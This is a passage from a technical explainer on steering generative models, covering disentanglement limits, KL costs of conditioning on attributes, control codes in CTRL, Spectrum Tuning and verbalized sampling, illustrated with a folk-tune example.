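and then proceeds exactly like model A. The joint density of two such numbers is proportional to exp(−(u₁² + u₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. The computed z₁ and z₂ are therefore independent and follow the same bell curve as before. Both models play every tune with the same probability, and no statistic of their output can tell them apart. Their dials, however, behave differently.

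| Setting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both dials at 0 | major, 60 seconds | major, 60 seconds |
| First dial at −1.5, second at 0 | minor, 60 seconds | minor, 49 seconds |
| First dial at 0, second at +1.5 | major, 75 seconds | minor, 71 seconds |

In model B, each dial affects both attributes. Any other angle would give another model with the same output, so there are infinitely many such models. Maximum likelihood scores them all equally, however large the corpus, because they assign the same probability to every tune it could contain.

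Locatello and colleagues extend this to any number of independent latent variables with a probability density. Their proof transforms each variable to follow a bell curve, applies a rotation that mixes all of them, and then reverses the first transformation. The overall distribution stays the same, but every new variable depends on every old one.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods meant to encourage separate dials, on seven collections of simple images with known attributes. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the dials separated the attributes. Adding the strength of the method's penalty raised this to 59%, and the random seed used in training accounted for the rest. No score that they could compute without labels reliably identified the good models. Models trained with settings that had worked well on a different collection did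 at least as well as a randomly chosen model 59% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

The theorem has limits. Model B does have a direction that changes only the key, which is to lower the first dial and raise the second by the same amount, but no one can identify that direction from the tunes alone. The theorem also covers arbitrary models, while real models and data may have structure that helps. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the same study, keeps this caveat and asks researchers to state which assumptions they build in.

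### How researchers found usable directions

Image researchers have found many useful directions in the latent spaces of trained generators. To find theirs, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier on celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as smiling, age and eyeglasses, then used it to score 500,000 images from a GAN. They needed that many partly because eyeglasses were rare in the training data. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring images and looked for a flat boundary between the two groups of latent codes. Moving a code z across the boundary to z + αn adds or removes the attribute, where n is the direction perpendicular to the boundary and α is the step size.

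For one GAN, such boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the held-out clear-cut images and over 75% of the remaining 480,000. After the search, the user can add glasses to almost any face by taking a step in the right direction, instead of sampling until a face with glasses appears, but large steps can turn the face into a different person.

The directions also picked up correlations from the data. Older people in the photographs were more often men and more often wore glasses, and the GAN's samples showed nearly the same correlations. As a result, making a face older tended to make it male. Shen and colleagues reduced the effect by removing the part of the age direction that pointed along the gender direction:

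n_age − (n_age · n_gender) n_gender.

This correction needs labels for gender as well as age, and further attributes that should stay fixed need labels of their own.

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found their directions without labels. They acknowledge that the original noise is spread equally in all directions, so none stands out, and they found that random directions mix pose with appearance. But StyleGAN, one of the generators they studied, first passes the noise through a small network, and the resulting codes are spread more widely in some directions than in others. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions of greatest spread in a million codes, and gave each direction a slider. A person could then move the sliders, watch the image change and name the useful directions.

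Their approach assumes that the largest variations inside the network correspond to changes people care about, and it relies on people to inspect the results and decide what each slider does. The assumption holds only in part. In a model of faces, one of the leading directions turned the head but also changed apparent gender. Applying it to only the first three layers of the network removed the gender change. In a model of cars, making a car sportier also put it on an open road. The slider for wrinkles aged adults but barely changed children, and no combination of sliders produced a masculine-looking child.

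In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) confirmed that these edits can be highly entangled. They obtained cleaner edits with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently. This method also assumes that the components combine linearly and don't follow bell curves. Rotating two variables generally leaves a detectable trace in the data unless both follow bell curves, as in models A and B. If the mixing can be nonlinear, that trace is no longer enough to identify the components, which is why the theorem also covers distributions with other shapes.

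### What a handle has to add

Any handle needs information that links the attribute to particular outputs, and random noise contains none. That information can come from annotations, a person watching what a slider changes, a rule that checks finished texts, or another model. Wu and colleagues leave the image generator unchanged and train a small network to turn fresh noise into latent codes whose images score well on a test the user chooses. The test can be a classifier, a head-pose estimator, or CLIP, a model that rates how well an image fits a caption. With CLIP, a user can request "a photo of a baby" from a generator trained on unlabelled faces.

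The control then inherits the errors of its source. When Wu and colleagues asked for faces "without makeup", CLIP steered the generator towards women, probably because people seldom mention the absence of make-up when they describe men. Unlike most corpora, text corpora often already contain the information that links attributes to content. If a collection of folk tunes has "in A minor" printed above the notes, a model trained to imitate it also learns which notes tend to follow those words.

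## How far must the output distribution move to meet a request?

A folk-tune model that has learned what follows the words "in A minor" lets a listener request that key, but the request changes which tunes are likely. However the control works, each request requires a minimum change that depends on how common the requested attribute already is. In the folk-tune examples below, the model matches its corpus fully, so p is the attribute's share of both the corpus and the model's output before any request.

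### When every output must have the attribute

Call the attribute A and its base rate p(A), and let q be any distribution that produces only outputs with the attribute. For each of these outputs, p(x) = p(A) × p(x|A), where p(x|A) is its probability under the conditional target. Putting this into the formula for the KL divergence gives

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / (p(A) p(x|A)) ) = −ln p(A) + D(q‖p(·|A)).

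The first term is the same for every q that meets the request. The second is zero if q is the conditional target and positive otherwise. The conditional target is therefore the smallest possible change, with a size of −ln p(A). For minor tunes this is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this proof and notes that the conditional target keeps the relative probabilities of all acceptable outputs. Each minor tune becomes five times as likely as before.

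Many other devices would also play nothing but minor tunes.

| What the device plays | Unavoidable cost | Extra cost | Total, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor tunes in corpus proportions | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Slow minor tunes only | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.83 |
| One minor tune, repeated forever | 1.61 | 5.30 | 6.91 |

A test that checks only the key gives all three devices a perfect score. Dymetman describes this as a basic weakness of yes-or-no rewards, which alone give no reason to prefer the varied device to the one that repeats itself. The KL divergence from the original model gives a reason to prefer the varied one.

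The required shift is also the natural logarithm of the average number of draws in rejection sampling, which is 1/p(A). For GPT-2, the shift is 5.0 nats when the output must contain the word "US" and 9.3 nats when it must contain "Vampire". Making an attribute half as common doubles the average number of draws but adds only 0.69 nats to the shift.

These figures are KL divergences with the controlled distribution as the first argument. If the corpus came first, as it does in maximum likelihood, the divergence would be infinite for all three devices.

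### When only a share must have it

Suppose the listener wants half of the tunes to be minor. The best answer is a tilted distribution, which multiplies the probability of every minor tune by the same factor and then rescales. If h(x) is 1 for minor tunes and 0 for major ones, and the factor is e^λ, then

p_λ(x) = p(x) e^(λh(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) e^(λh(x)).

In the corpus the odds of minor against major are 1 to 4, so the factor has to be 4. The 160 slow minor tunes then count as 640 and the 40 fast ones as 160, for a total of 800 against 800 major tunes. The cost is

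0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.22 nats.

To see why no other distribution does better, take any q in which half the tunes are minor. The logarithm of p_λ(x)/p(x) is λh(x) − ln Z, and its average under q is 0.5λ − ln Z. That number is the same for every such q, including p_λ itself, so

D(q‖p) = D(q‖p_λ) + D(p_λ‖p).

Khalifa and colleagues use this result, which is called the Pythagorean identity because the divergences add like the squared sides of a right-angled triangle. For example, a device that played minor tunes half the time but left out the fast ones would be 0.11 nats from the tilted distribution and 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33 nats from the corpus.

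Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Distributions*, called the closest acceptable distribution the I-projection and showed that there can be only one if the set of acceptable distributions is convex, meaning that any blend of two acceptable distributions is also acceptable. Requirements on averages always define a convex set.

Dymetman also works out formulas for the yes-or-no case, which give the following figures for the folk tunes.

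| Share of minor tunes | Odds multiplied by | Cost in nats | Share of slow tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 36% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.22 | 52.5% |
| 80% | 16 | 0.83 | 69% |
| 90% | 36 | 1.15 | 74.5% |
| 99% | 396 | 1.54 | 79.5% |
| 100% | infinite | 1.61 | 80% |

Raising the share of minor tunes from 90% to 100% moves the output distribution 0.46 nats further from the corpus, twice as much as raising it from 20% to 50%. A listener who accepts an occasional major tune therefore gets a distribution noticeably closer to the corpus.

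The effect of multiplying the odds by a given factor depends on the attribute's base rate. A factor of 4 raises the share of minor tunes from 20% to 50%, but it raises an attribute with a base rate of 1% to only about 4%. Dymetman therefore recommends specifying the target share instead of the strength of the tilt, although this requires an estimate of the base rate.

In the biographies that Khalifa and colleagues generated, raising the share about women from 7.4% to half multiplies the odds that a biography is about a woman by 12.5 and moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.65 nats. Generating only biographies of scientists would move it by 4.2 nats.

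Rejection sampling can produce a tilted distribution exactly. If a fifth of a model's tunes are minor, developers can raise that share to half by keeping every minor tune and discarding three-quarters of the major ones at random, which takes an average of 2.5 draws per tune kept. They can also train a model towards the tilted distribution, though the trained model may not reach it.

### What comes along uninvited

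Asking for only minor tunes also raises the share of slow tunes from 36% to 80% (last column of the table), though nobody requested that change. Since 80% of minor tunes but only 25% of major tunes are slow, each percentage point added to the share of minor tunes raises the share of slow tunes by 0.55 points.

If a request for minor music also makes the output slower, the result should suit someone who wants ordinary minor tunes, which are slow, but not someone who needs minor music for a chase scene. The traits that accompany a minor key also depend on the corpus. In Western classical music, minor keys go with slow tempos in the Baroque and Classical periods, but with faster tempos in the Romantic period.

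A listener can ask for minor tunes and also ask to keep the share of slow ones at 36%. The extra cost is the divergence from the conditional target,

0.36 ln(0.36/0.8) + 0.64 ln(0.64/0.2) = 0.46 nats,

which brings the total to 2.07. Asking for only fast minor tunes costs 3.22 nats, compared with 1.83 for only slow ones. Requests that go against a correlation in the corpus are more expensive than requests that follow it.

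If only half the tunes have to be minor, keeping the overall share of slow tunes at 36% increases the required shift in the output distribution from 0.22 to 0.30 nats. It also makes the tunes less typical of their keys, because the slow share falls from 80% to 61% among minor tunes and from 25% to 11% among major tunes.

The two requirements also have to be solved together. If a program first tilts the corpus to 50% minor tunes and then tilts the result back to 36% slow ones, the share of minor tunes drops to 41%. Working in stages doesn't cause this problem when the first requirement applies to every output, because once all the tunes are minor, tilting them towards a faster tempo can't bring back the major ones. Wu and colleagues, who define their targets for images by the same rule of smallest KL divergence, also work in stages. Their faces "without makeup" were mostly female, so they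 rebalanced them by gender in a second step.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured such side effects in language models. They asked models to rewrite texts with specific changes in reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length. When Meta's Llama 3.3 was asked to make a text harder, with no instruction about formality, it tended to make the text more formal as well. The two attributes can change separately, because the difficulty score depends on sentence and word length, while the formality score depends on the mix of parts of speech.

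They scaled each attribute from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the requested text and the model's output. For Llama 3.3, this error was 0.404 when difficulty and formality were supposed to move in the same direction and 0.535 when they were supposed to move in opposite directions. The folk-tune results would suggest this pattern, but correlations in the training data may explain only part of it. A preliminary test by Chang and colleagues suggests that the models themselves add to the entanglement.

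### Setting proportions while a diffusion model runs

In *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, Luan, Ng and Ling (2026) control the proportions of attributes in an image generator's output without retraining it. Their program generates a batch of images, and a classifier estimates how likely each image is to belong to each group. The program averages these estimates to get the batch's proportions and compares them with the target using a KL divergence. It then works backwards through the generation steps to find adjustments that would bring the proportions closer to the target, and generates the batch again with those adjustments. It repeats this cycle several times, with a penalty for large adjustments to keep the images realistic.

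They tested the method on a generator trained on photographs of faces. In the table, the distance from the target is the share of images that would have to change groups to meet the target exactly.

| Target: equal shares of | Distance, plain sampling | Distance, adjusted | FID, plain sampling | FID, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three age groups | 21% | 2.3% | 50.7 | 48.6 |
| Four racial groups | 56% | 2.8% | 50.7 | 45.6 |
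| All 24 combinations of age, gender and race | 57% | 11% | 46.3 | 41.3 |

The last target also removes any correlation between the three attributes, so it corresponds to fixing both the key and the tempo of the folk tunes. A rival method, which guides generation using a rough estimate of the finished image, left the ages 15% from the target and worsened the FID to 115.

The gains were modest when there were many small groups. For equal shares of 100 kinds of object, the distance fell from 18.6% to 14.1%. The method also needs extra computation and a reasonably large batch, because a few images give a poor estimate of proportions.

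The images may not follow the tilted distribution, because the method penalizes the size of the adjustments, which is only a proxy for the KL divergence from the original generator. Luan and colleagues say their method meets age targets by changing details such as wrinkles and face shapes. A batch can therefore have the right proportion of older faces even if those faces aren't typical of the ones the generator would normally produce. At least one of the scores for how well the images meet the target also comes from the classifier that steers them, so the results may look better than they are.

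### When separate requests add up to the corpus

A listener who asks for minor tunes hears something far from the corpus. But other listeners ask for major tunes, and everything the model plays for all of them can still match the corpus. Let r(a) be the share of requests for attribute a, and suppose that the model answers each request with the exact conditional target. The total output is then

Σ r(a) p(x|a),

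where the sum runs over the possible requests. If requests arrive at corpus frequencies, so that r(a) = p(a), this sum is p(x). With 80% of requests for major and 20% for minor, the model plays every kind of tune as often as it appears in the corpus, and each listener gets the right key every time.

Meeting a single request moves the output distribution an average of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats from the corpus distribution. The combined output across all requests is at a distance of zero, because the shifts go in opposite directions and cancel out.

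If half the requests are for minor tunes, the cancellation is incomplete. The total output then has 52.5% slow tunes and is 0.22 nats from the corpus. It is identical to the tilted distribution for a 50% share of minor tunes. On average, meeting a request moves the output 0.92 nats from the corpus. Of this, 0.69 reflects the difference between what the two groups of listeners hear, and the remaining 0.22 is the shift in the total.

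People may not bother to ask for what they would get anyway. Suppose 20% of the tunes in the corpus are minor, and 20% of listeners ask for minor tunes while the rest ask for nothing in particular. If the model gives the rest unconditional samples, 36% of all the tunes it plays are minor, because the second group also hears some. To match the corpus, the model would have to play only major tunes for everyone who expressed no preference.

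Chang and colleagues note that data from real chats overrepresent common combinations of requests. For example, people often ask for a text to be more formal and longer, but rarely more formal and shorter. Requests that follow familiar correlations should shift the overall output distribution less than requests that ignore them, but users won't necessarily make them as often as matching texts appear in the corpus.

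The cancellation also depends on the outputs for each request having the same distribution as the corpus tunes that satisfy it. If the model answers every request for a major tune with a single major tune, and every request for a minor tune with a single minor tune, the keys still appear in the right proportions, but the combined output distribution is 6.4 nats from the corpus.

### Limits of the calculation

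Some requests have no support in the corpus. If someone asks for a tune in the Lydian mode and the corpus contains none, p(A) is zero, so the required divergence is infinite and there is no conditional target. Khalifa and colleagues therefore assume in their theorem that at least one distribution over the model's possible outputs meets the requirements. Language models usually assign some probability to almost any string, so the formula still gives a finite value, but the conditional target then reflects whatever the model does where it had no training examples.

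Rare attributes cause a similar problem when a program estimates the tilt from samples, because reweighting the samples can't create a combination that none of them has. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, wanted to make the shapes of generated proteins more like those of natural ones. With 2,500 samples, one of their two methods could find a suitable tilt only after they reduced the number of requirements from 99 to 15.

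A model's own errors matter more when the requested attribute is rarer, as a classifier's false positives do. If one output in 1,000 is garbled but still passes as having the attribute, garbled outputs make up 0.5% of the passing outputs when 20% of all outputs pass, but half of them when only 0.2% pass.

When the model's proportions are wrong, however, control can bring its output closer to the corpus. If a folk-tune model plays only 10% minor tunes, tilting it back to the correct 20% produces a KL divergence of 0.044 nats from the model. Smith and colleagues describe several models with skewed proportions. When they asked an image generator for wildlife, about 36% of the pictures showed lions and fewer than 7% showed foxes or wolves. When a post-trained language model continued children's stories about a lawyer, the lawyer was a woman in only 18% of them, although women made up 41% of American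 attorneys in 2024. Moving this model to equal numbers of men and women would overshoot the real-world share but still bring the output much closer to it. A small KL divergence from the model is therefore a good sign only if the model's proportions were right to begin with.

Errors in the classifier also affect the result. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of minor tunes but also labels 10% of major tunes as minor, so that it labels 26% of the corpus as minor. If a program tilts the distribution until 50% of tunes are labelled minor, only 36% are really minor. This tilt is the smallest change that brings the labelled share to 50%, but the listener wanted 50% of the tunes to be really minor.

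Finally, many users want outputs that are better than is typical of the corpus. The conditional target for "minor" includes dull minor tunes as well as good ones, in their usual proportions. A user can tilt the distribution towards high values of a quality score, but a score, unlike a yes-or-no attribute, may have no obvious stopping point. If scores follow a bell curve, raising the average by k standard deviations this way moves the distribution by k²/2 nats, which is 2 nats for two standard deviations and 8 for four. If a request for outputs above some very high score required a move of 20 nats, rejection sampling would need about 485 million draws per success, and the accepted output would be good only if the score measured its quality accurately.

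## How well do labels and prompts steer a model?

Rejection sampling takes five draws on average to get one minor tune. If every tune in the corpus is labeled with its key, a model can learn the conditional target during training, and one draw is enough. Researchers call this conditional training.

### Training on labels

In conditional training, the model sees a label c before each item x and learns to predict the item given the label. At use, the user sets the label and the model draws from its distribution for that label. The training score is the average log-probability of the items given their labels. For a model q it equals

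−H(x|c) − Σ p(c) D( p(·|c) ‖ q(·|c) ),

where H(x|c) is the average entropy among items that share a label. As in training without labels, the score is highest when the divergence is zero, here under every label. A perfectly trained model therefore samples from the exact conditional target for any label in the corpus.

For the four kinds of folk tune, adding a key label raises the best possible score from −1.050 to −0.550. The difference, 0.50 nats, is the amount of information the label carries about the tune. It is also the average distance that a request for a key moves the output, if users request each key as often as it appears in the corpus.

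Because the formula weights each label by p(c), a model can score well and still handle rare labels badly. If a label covers one tune in 1,000, an error of one nat under that label lowers the score by only 0.001. Conditional training also has the fewest examples of rare attributes, which take the longest to obtain by rejection sampling.

### Control codes in CTRL

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, applied the idea to a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, trained on 140 gigabytes of text. They took labels from information that came with the text, mainly its source, instead of labelling by hand. Wikipedia, Amazon reviews and individual Reddit forums each had a control code, which appeared at the start of every training sequence from that source.

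The same opening continues differently under different codes. After "A knife", the code for horror stories led to a scene with a spider and a scream, and the code for reviews led to praise for a sharp kitchen tool. Users can add more codes, such as a star rating for a review. Many training texts also began with their web address, so a user can specify a topic and a date by making up an address. An invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced text naming Bush and Blair when it contained the year 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

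These are selected examples, and Keskar and colleagues don't report how often a code fails. They also recommend nearly always choosing the most probable next token, with a penalty for repetition, because plain sampling sometimes gives a wrong answer to a factual question. With those settings, CTRL wouldn't sample from the conditional target even if it had learned that target perfectly.

*Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) points to the main practical drawback of labels, which is that someone has to create a corpus with the right ones, and the finished model offers only those. For example, a user can't request wedding tunes from a model trained on tunes labeled only by key.

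### Wrong labels, missing labels and new combinations

A model trained on wrong labels learns the errors. The classifier from the previous section recognises 90% of minor tunes and mistakes 10% of major tunes for minor. If it labelled the folk-tune corpus, it would put the label "minor" on 180 minor tunes and 80 major ones. A model that learned these labels perfectly would play a major tune 31% of the time when the user set the label to "minor".

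Labels missing at random do little harm, since the labelled tunes still represent the whole corpus. But people tend to label what they find worth mentioning. If editors wrote the key on all 160 slow minor tunes and on only 10 of the 40 fast ones, the model would learn that 94% of tunes labelled "minor" are slow, when the true figure for minor tunes is 80%.

Wrong labels matter less when the labels are meant to keep a model's output varied than when users rely on them to control it. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had a language model tag passages of a training corpus with their topic, location, characters and similar attributes. The model they trained on this corpus writes its own tags before each text. For example, it might write "Baghdad" and then a story set there. They note that an occasional wrong tag does no harm, because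 the method only needs the tags to vary as much as the corpus does.

Later instruction training changed how the model writes a text from its tags but not how it chooses the tags. On a measure of how much stories vary in setting, genre and other attributes, the largest model scored 8.30, compared with 8.56 for an ordinary base model and 6.88 after ordinary instruction training. When the largest model skipped the tags while generating stories, its score dropped to 7.01.

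Users may also combine labels that never occur together in the corpus. If a corpus contains minor tunes and fast tunes but no fast minor ones, the training score doesn't measure what the model does when a user sets both labels, so the result depends on how the network happens to generalise. Keskar and colleagues show two cases where this went well, though two cases don't show how often such combinations work. Combining the code for a diet forum with a request for translation gave alternating English and German sentences about losing weight. Given the code for a politics forum and a French opening, the model continued in French.

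### Prompts to a base model

A base model without labels can still take a prompt, which is simply the beginning of a text. The probability of a continuation is

p(continuation | prompt) = p(prompt followed by continuation) / p(prompt).

Plain sampling from a prompt gives the same distribution as drawing whole texts until one begins with those words. This distribution is the conditional target for the attribute "begins with this prompt".

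Users want an answer to their request, but text that begins with a request may continue in many other ways. For example, "Write a tune in A minor" could come from a page of homework, where the next line is "Write a tune in D major". A base model that matches its corpus perfectly will produce the second exercise as often as the corpus does.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe what happens with a sum over the possible sources f of the text:

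p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far).

The paper's example is a corpus made up of Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a source label, the model has to infer the source from the text so far, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can change that inference. A label lets the user supply f directly, so the last factor drops out.

Suppose a text that contains a request for a tune has a 70% chance of being a page of homework and a 30% chance of being a tune book, and that the probability of a tune directly following a request is 0.02 in homework and 0.8 in a tune book. If the user puts one example of a request and its tune before the real request, the odds in favour of the tune book become 0.3 × 0.8 to 0.7 × 0.02, or about 17 to 1, which raises its probability from 30% to 94%.

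Real base models behave much like this. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested base models on 22 tasks with many correct answers that a program can check. With only a description of the task, fewer than 20% of the outputs were valid. Three examples in the prompt, even without the description, raised the average number of different valid answers in 100 attempts from 6 to 37.

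Keskar and colleagues used CTRL to infer which sources a text most likely came from. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a source given a text is proportional to p(text | source) × p(source). They gave every source the same prior probability, because priors based on each source's share of the corpus favoured large sources too strongly. The results were sensitive to trivial details. For "Global warming is a lie.", the three most likely sources included a forum for conspiracy theories, but without the full stop, a forum for simple explanations replaced it.

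A few words can also change how varied the continuation is. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that a few stylistic opening tokens, such as "Sure", can make a base model's next-token choices about as narrow as those of a post-trained model. Base models may therefore already predict a narrow range of continuations for text that begins like an assistant's reply. If so, some of the uniformity of chatbots comes from the base model's training corpus.

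### When the text outweighs the label

A model learns to use a label in training only if the label helps it predict the text. Castillo and colleagues express the possible improvement in prediction as the information the label adds to the preceding text. After eight bars of plainly minor music, the label "minor" adds almost no information, so the model can learn to rely on the bars alone. If a user sets the label to "minor" but supplies eight major bars, the model may well continue in major.

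To remedy this, they make the preceding text less informative by cutting documents into segments and splicing them together during training, so the next segment is harder to guess from the one before. They also process the labels in a separate part of the network, which the text can't alter. Their labels cover 844 kinds of content, and each can mark a feature as present in or absent from the next segment. They built this large vocabulary because developers who choose a few labels before training have to start again if they later need others.

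The resulting model, MANCELLE-3B, could be steered more strongly than a comparable open model could with prompts or direct changes to its internal activations, and its steering was more resistant to text designed to undo it. Its steering was only competitive with that of a stronger model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but it was much more robust, and MANCELLE-3B was trained on less than 5% as many tokens.

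When the user sets no labels, the model predicts which features the next segment will have and uses the highest-scoring ones as labels. It doesn't draw features in proportion to their probabilities, so its unsteered text probably contains rare features less often than the corpus does, though a good match to the corpus was not the aim.

### How instruction tuning affects steering by example

Most people use models that have had further training to follow instructions, which fixes the homework problem. In the 22 tasks with checkable answers, instruction-tuned models gave valid outputs more than 70% of the time from a description alone. Sorensen and colleagues asked what this training does to three other abilities:

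- In-context steerability is the ability to change predictions in response to new information in the prompt, such as examples of one person's opinions.
- Coverage of valid outputs is the ability to produce many of the acceptable answers.
- Distributional alignment is the ability to produce each answer with the right frequency.

To test them, they assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many tasks, the model predicts how a particular person will answer a survey or rate a text. Others involve poems of a given form or random draws from a numerical distribution. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, using the best of three prompt formats for each instruction-tuned model.

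On tasks with a fixed set of answers, instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what such models train on. On free-text tasks, Sorensen and colleagues measured loss, the negative log-probability of the true output, which is lower for better predictions. The instruction-tuned models had higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and lower loss in 2.

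Instruction tuning didn't make the models generally worse at using examples. On eight capability tests where each question has one correct answer, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2.

The base Gemma model and its instruction-tuned version predicted people's answers to World Values Survey questions with similar accuracy (42.1% and 40.4%) but very different losses (1.50 and 4.10). The base model assigned a geometric average probability of 22% to the answer the person chose, while the instruction-tuned model assigned less than 2%. Both models often ranked the same answer highest, but the instruction-tuned model assigned almost no probability to the others.

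In controlled experiments, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (*What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, 2026) found that training a model towards one side of a value disagreement also makes it harder to steer to the other side with an explicit instruction.

### The Spectrum Tuning method

Sorensen and colleagues then trained the base models on part of their collection and kept tasks from separate sources for testing. Each training sequence contains a description of a task followed by several outputs from the same source in random order. Some tasks also have an input for each output, such as a survey question. The researchers computed the loss only on the outputs, so that the model wouldn't learn to write descriptions or questions. In 20% of sequences they left out the description and ignored the loss on the first output, because the model would have no way to predict it. They trained for only one pass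 through the data, since repeated passes could teach the model to reproduce particular answers.

A model must predict the first output from the description alone, so its best prediction spreads probability over all outputs that fit the description. It can predict later outputs better by also learning from the earlier ones. Suppose 20% of the tunes are minor in half of all villages, and 80% are minor in the other half. The first tune from a village then has a 50% chance of being minor. After one minor tune, the chance that the next is minor rises to 68%, and after two it rises to 76%. Maximum likelihood training favours these exact probabilities because they match how often the next tune is minor in the training sequences.

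The table gives averages over the three model families. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a variant of KL divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it stays finite even when one gives zero probability to an outcome the other can produce.

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different valid answers in 100, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
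| Different valid answers in 100, three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Different valid answers in 100, description and examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

The gain over base models is largest when there are no examples. With examples, the base models already have most of the advantage over instruction-tuned models.

Loss shows a similar pattern. On held-out tasks with fixed answers, Spectrum Tuning had lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy changed less, improving in 3 comparisons, falling in 2 and tying in 10. On free text, Spectrum Tuning matched the base model in 28 cases, did better in 4 and worse in 1.

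Spectrum Tuning also produced the best calibration in 9 of 15 comparisons. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. On the World Values Survey, the average gap between the probabilities a model assigned and its actual accuracy was 0.6 percentage points for the Gemma model after Spectrum Tuning, 1.5 for the base version and 22.3 for the instruction-tuned version.

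Sorensen and colleagues tested distributional alignment on seven held-out datasets, mostly of human opinions and ratings. Spectrum Tuning came closer to the target than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in 1. These scores understate the base models' errors, because the calculation rescales the probabilities of the valid answers to sum to one and so ignores any probability placed on invalid answers. Base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, compared with over 90% for Spectrum Tuning.

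The data mattered as well as the method. Training in the same format on tasks with one right answer gave a divergence of 0.111, compared with 0.086 for an equally small sample of the varied tasks. With the loss computed only on the first output of each sequence, the model gave 33 different valid answers when prompted with examples alone, down from 42.

The method doesn't produce a finished assistant. On one set of open-ended chat requests, the Gemma version gave more valid, distinct answers than both the base and instruction-tuned models. Human judges rated the validity. On a second set it was no better than the base model, and it often failed precise instructions such as "In five words". On general capability tests it scored about as well as the base models and usually below the instruction-tuned ones.

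### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Users of commercial models usually can't retrain them, but they can change the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities".

They argue that human raters prefer familiar text, and that training on their ratings exaggerates whatever the base model already found likely. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the answer that was more probable under a base model more helpful. If a reward includes α times the base model's log-probability, and training penalizes the KL divergence from the base model with strength β, then among equally good answers the ideal result is proportional to

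p_base(x)^(1 + α/β).

When α equals β, the exponent is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5 applied to whole answers.

A model trained this way returns its most likely joke when a user asks for one. When a user asks for five, its most likely response is a list, and a typical list contains different jokes. Having the model state a probability for each joke is meant to restore the base model's proportions as well. *Verbalized Sampling* includes a proof that such a list can reproduce the base model's distribution, but only if it contains every possible answer with an accurate probability. A list can include all 50 US states, but not every possible joke or story. In the paper's example, the five coffee jokes have stated probabilities of 0.07 to 0.18, which are far too high to be the probabilities of those exact wordings and make sense only as rough weights.

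The experiments compare the method with plain requests for a list. The diversity score is 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between answers. Another language model judged the quality of the answers.

| Task | Measure | One answer | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| | Quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories | Diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
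| | Quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes | Diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| | Quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Asking for a list, even without probabilities, accounts for between 59% and 89% of the gain in diversity. Adding probabilities made more of a difference when human raters judged stories. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated diversity at 2.74 for single answers, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities.

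More diverse output isn't necessarily a better match. A user can raise diversity further by asking only for answers that the model rates as unlikely, say with a probability below 0.001. A simulation of conversations about giving to charity is better evidence of matching, because real people had taken part in the same exercise. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donation amounts came closer to the real distribution.

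Later tests are less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all possible answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities, though a small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities. *Creative Priming* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that the earlier method produced high diversity on four newer models but lowered judged quality on two of them. For GPT-5.4, quality fell from 89.7 with direct requests to 85.2. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories at once increased variety in instruction-tuned models, but not to the level of their base models.

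### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

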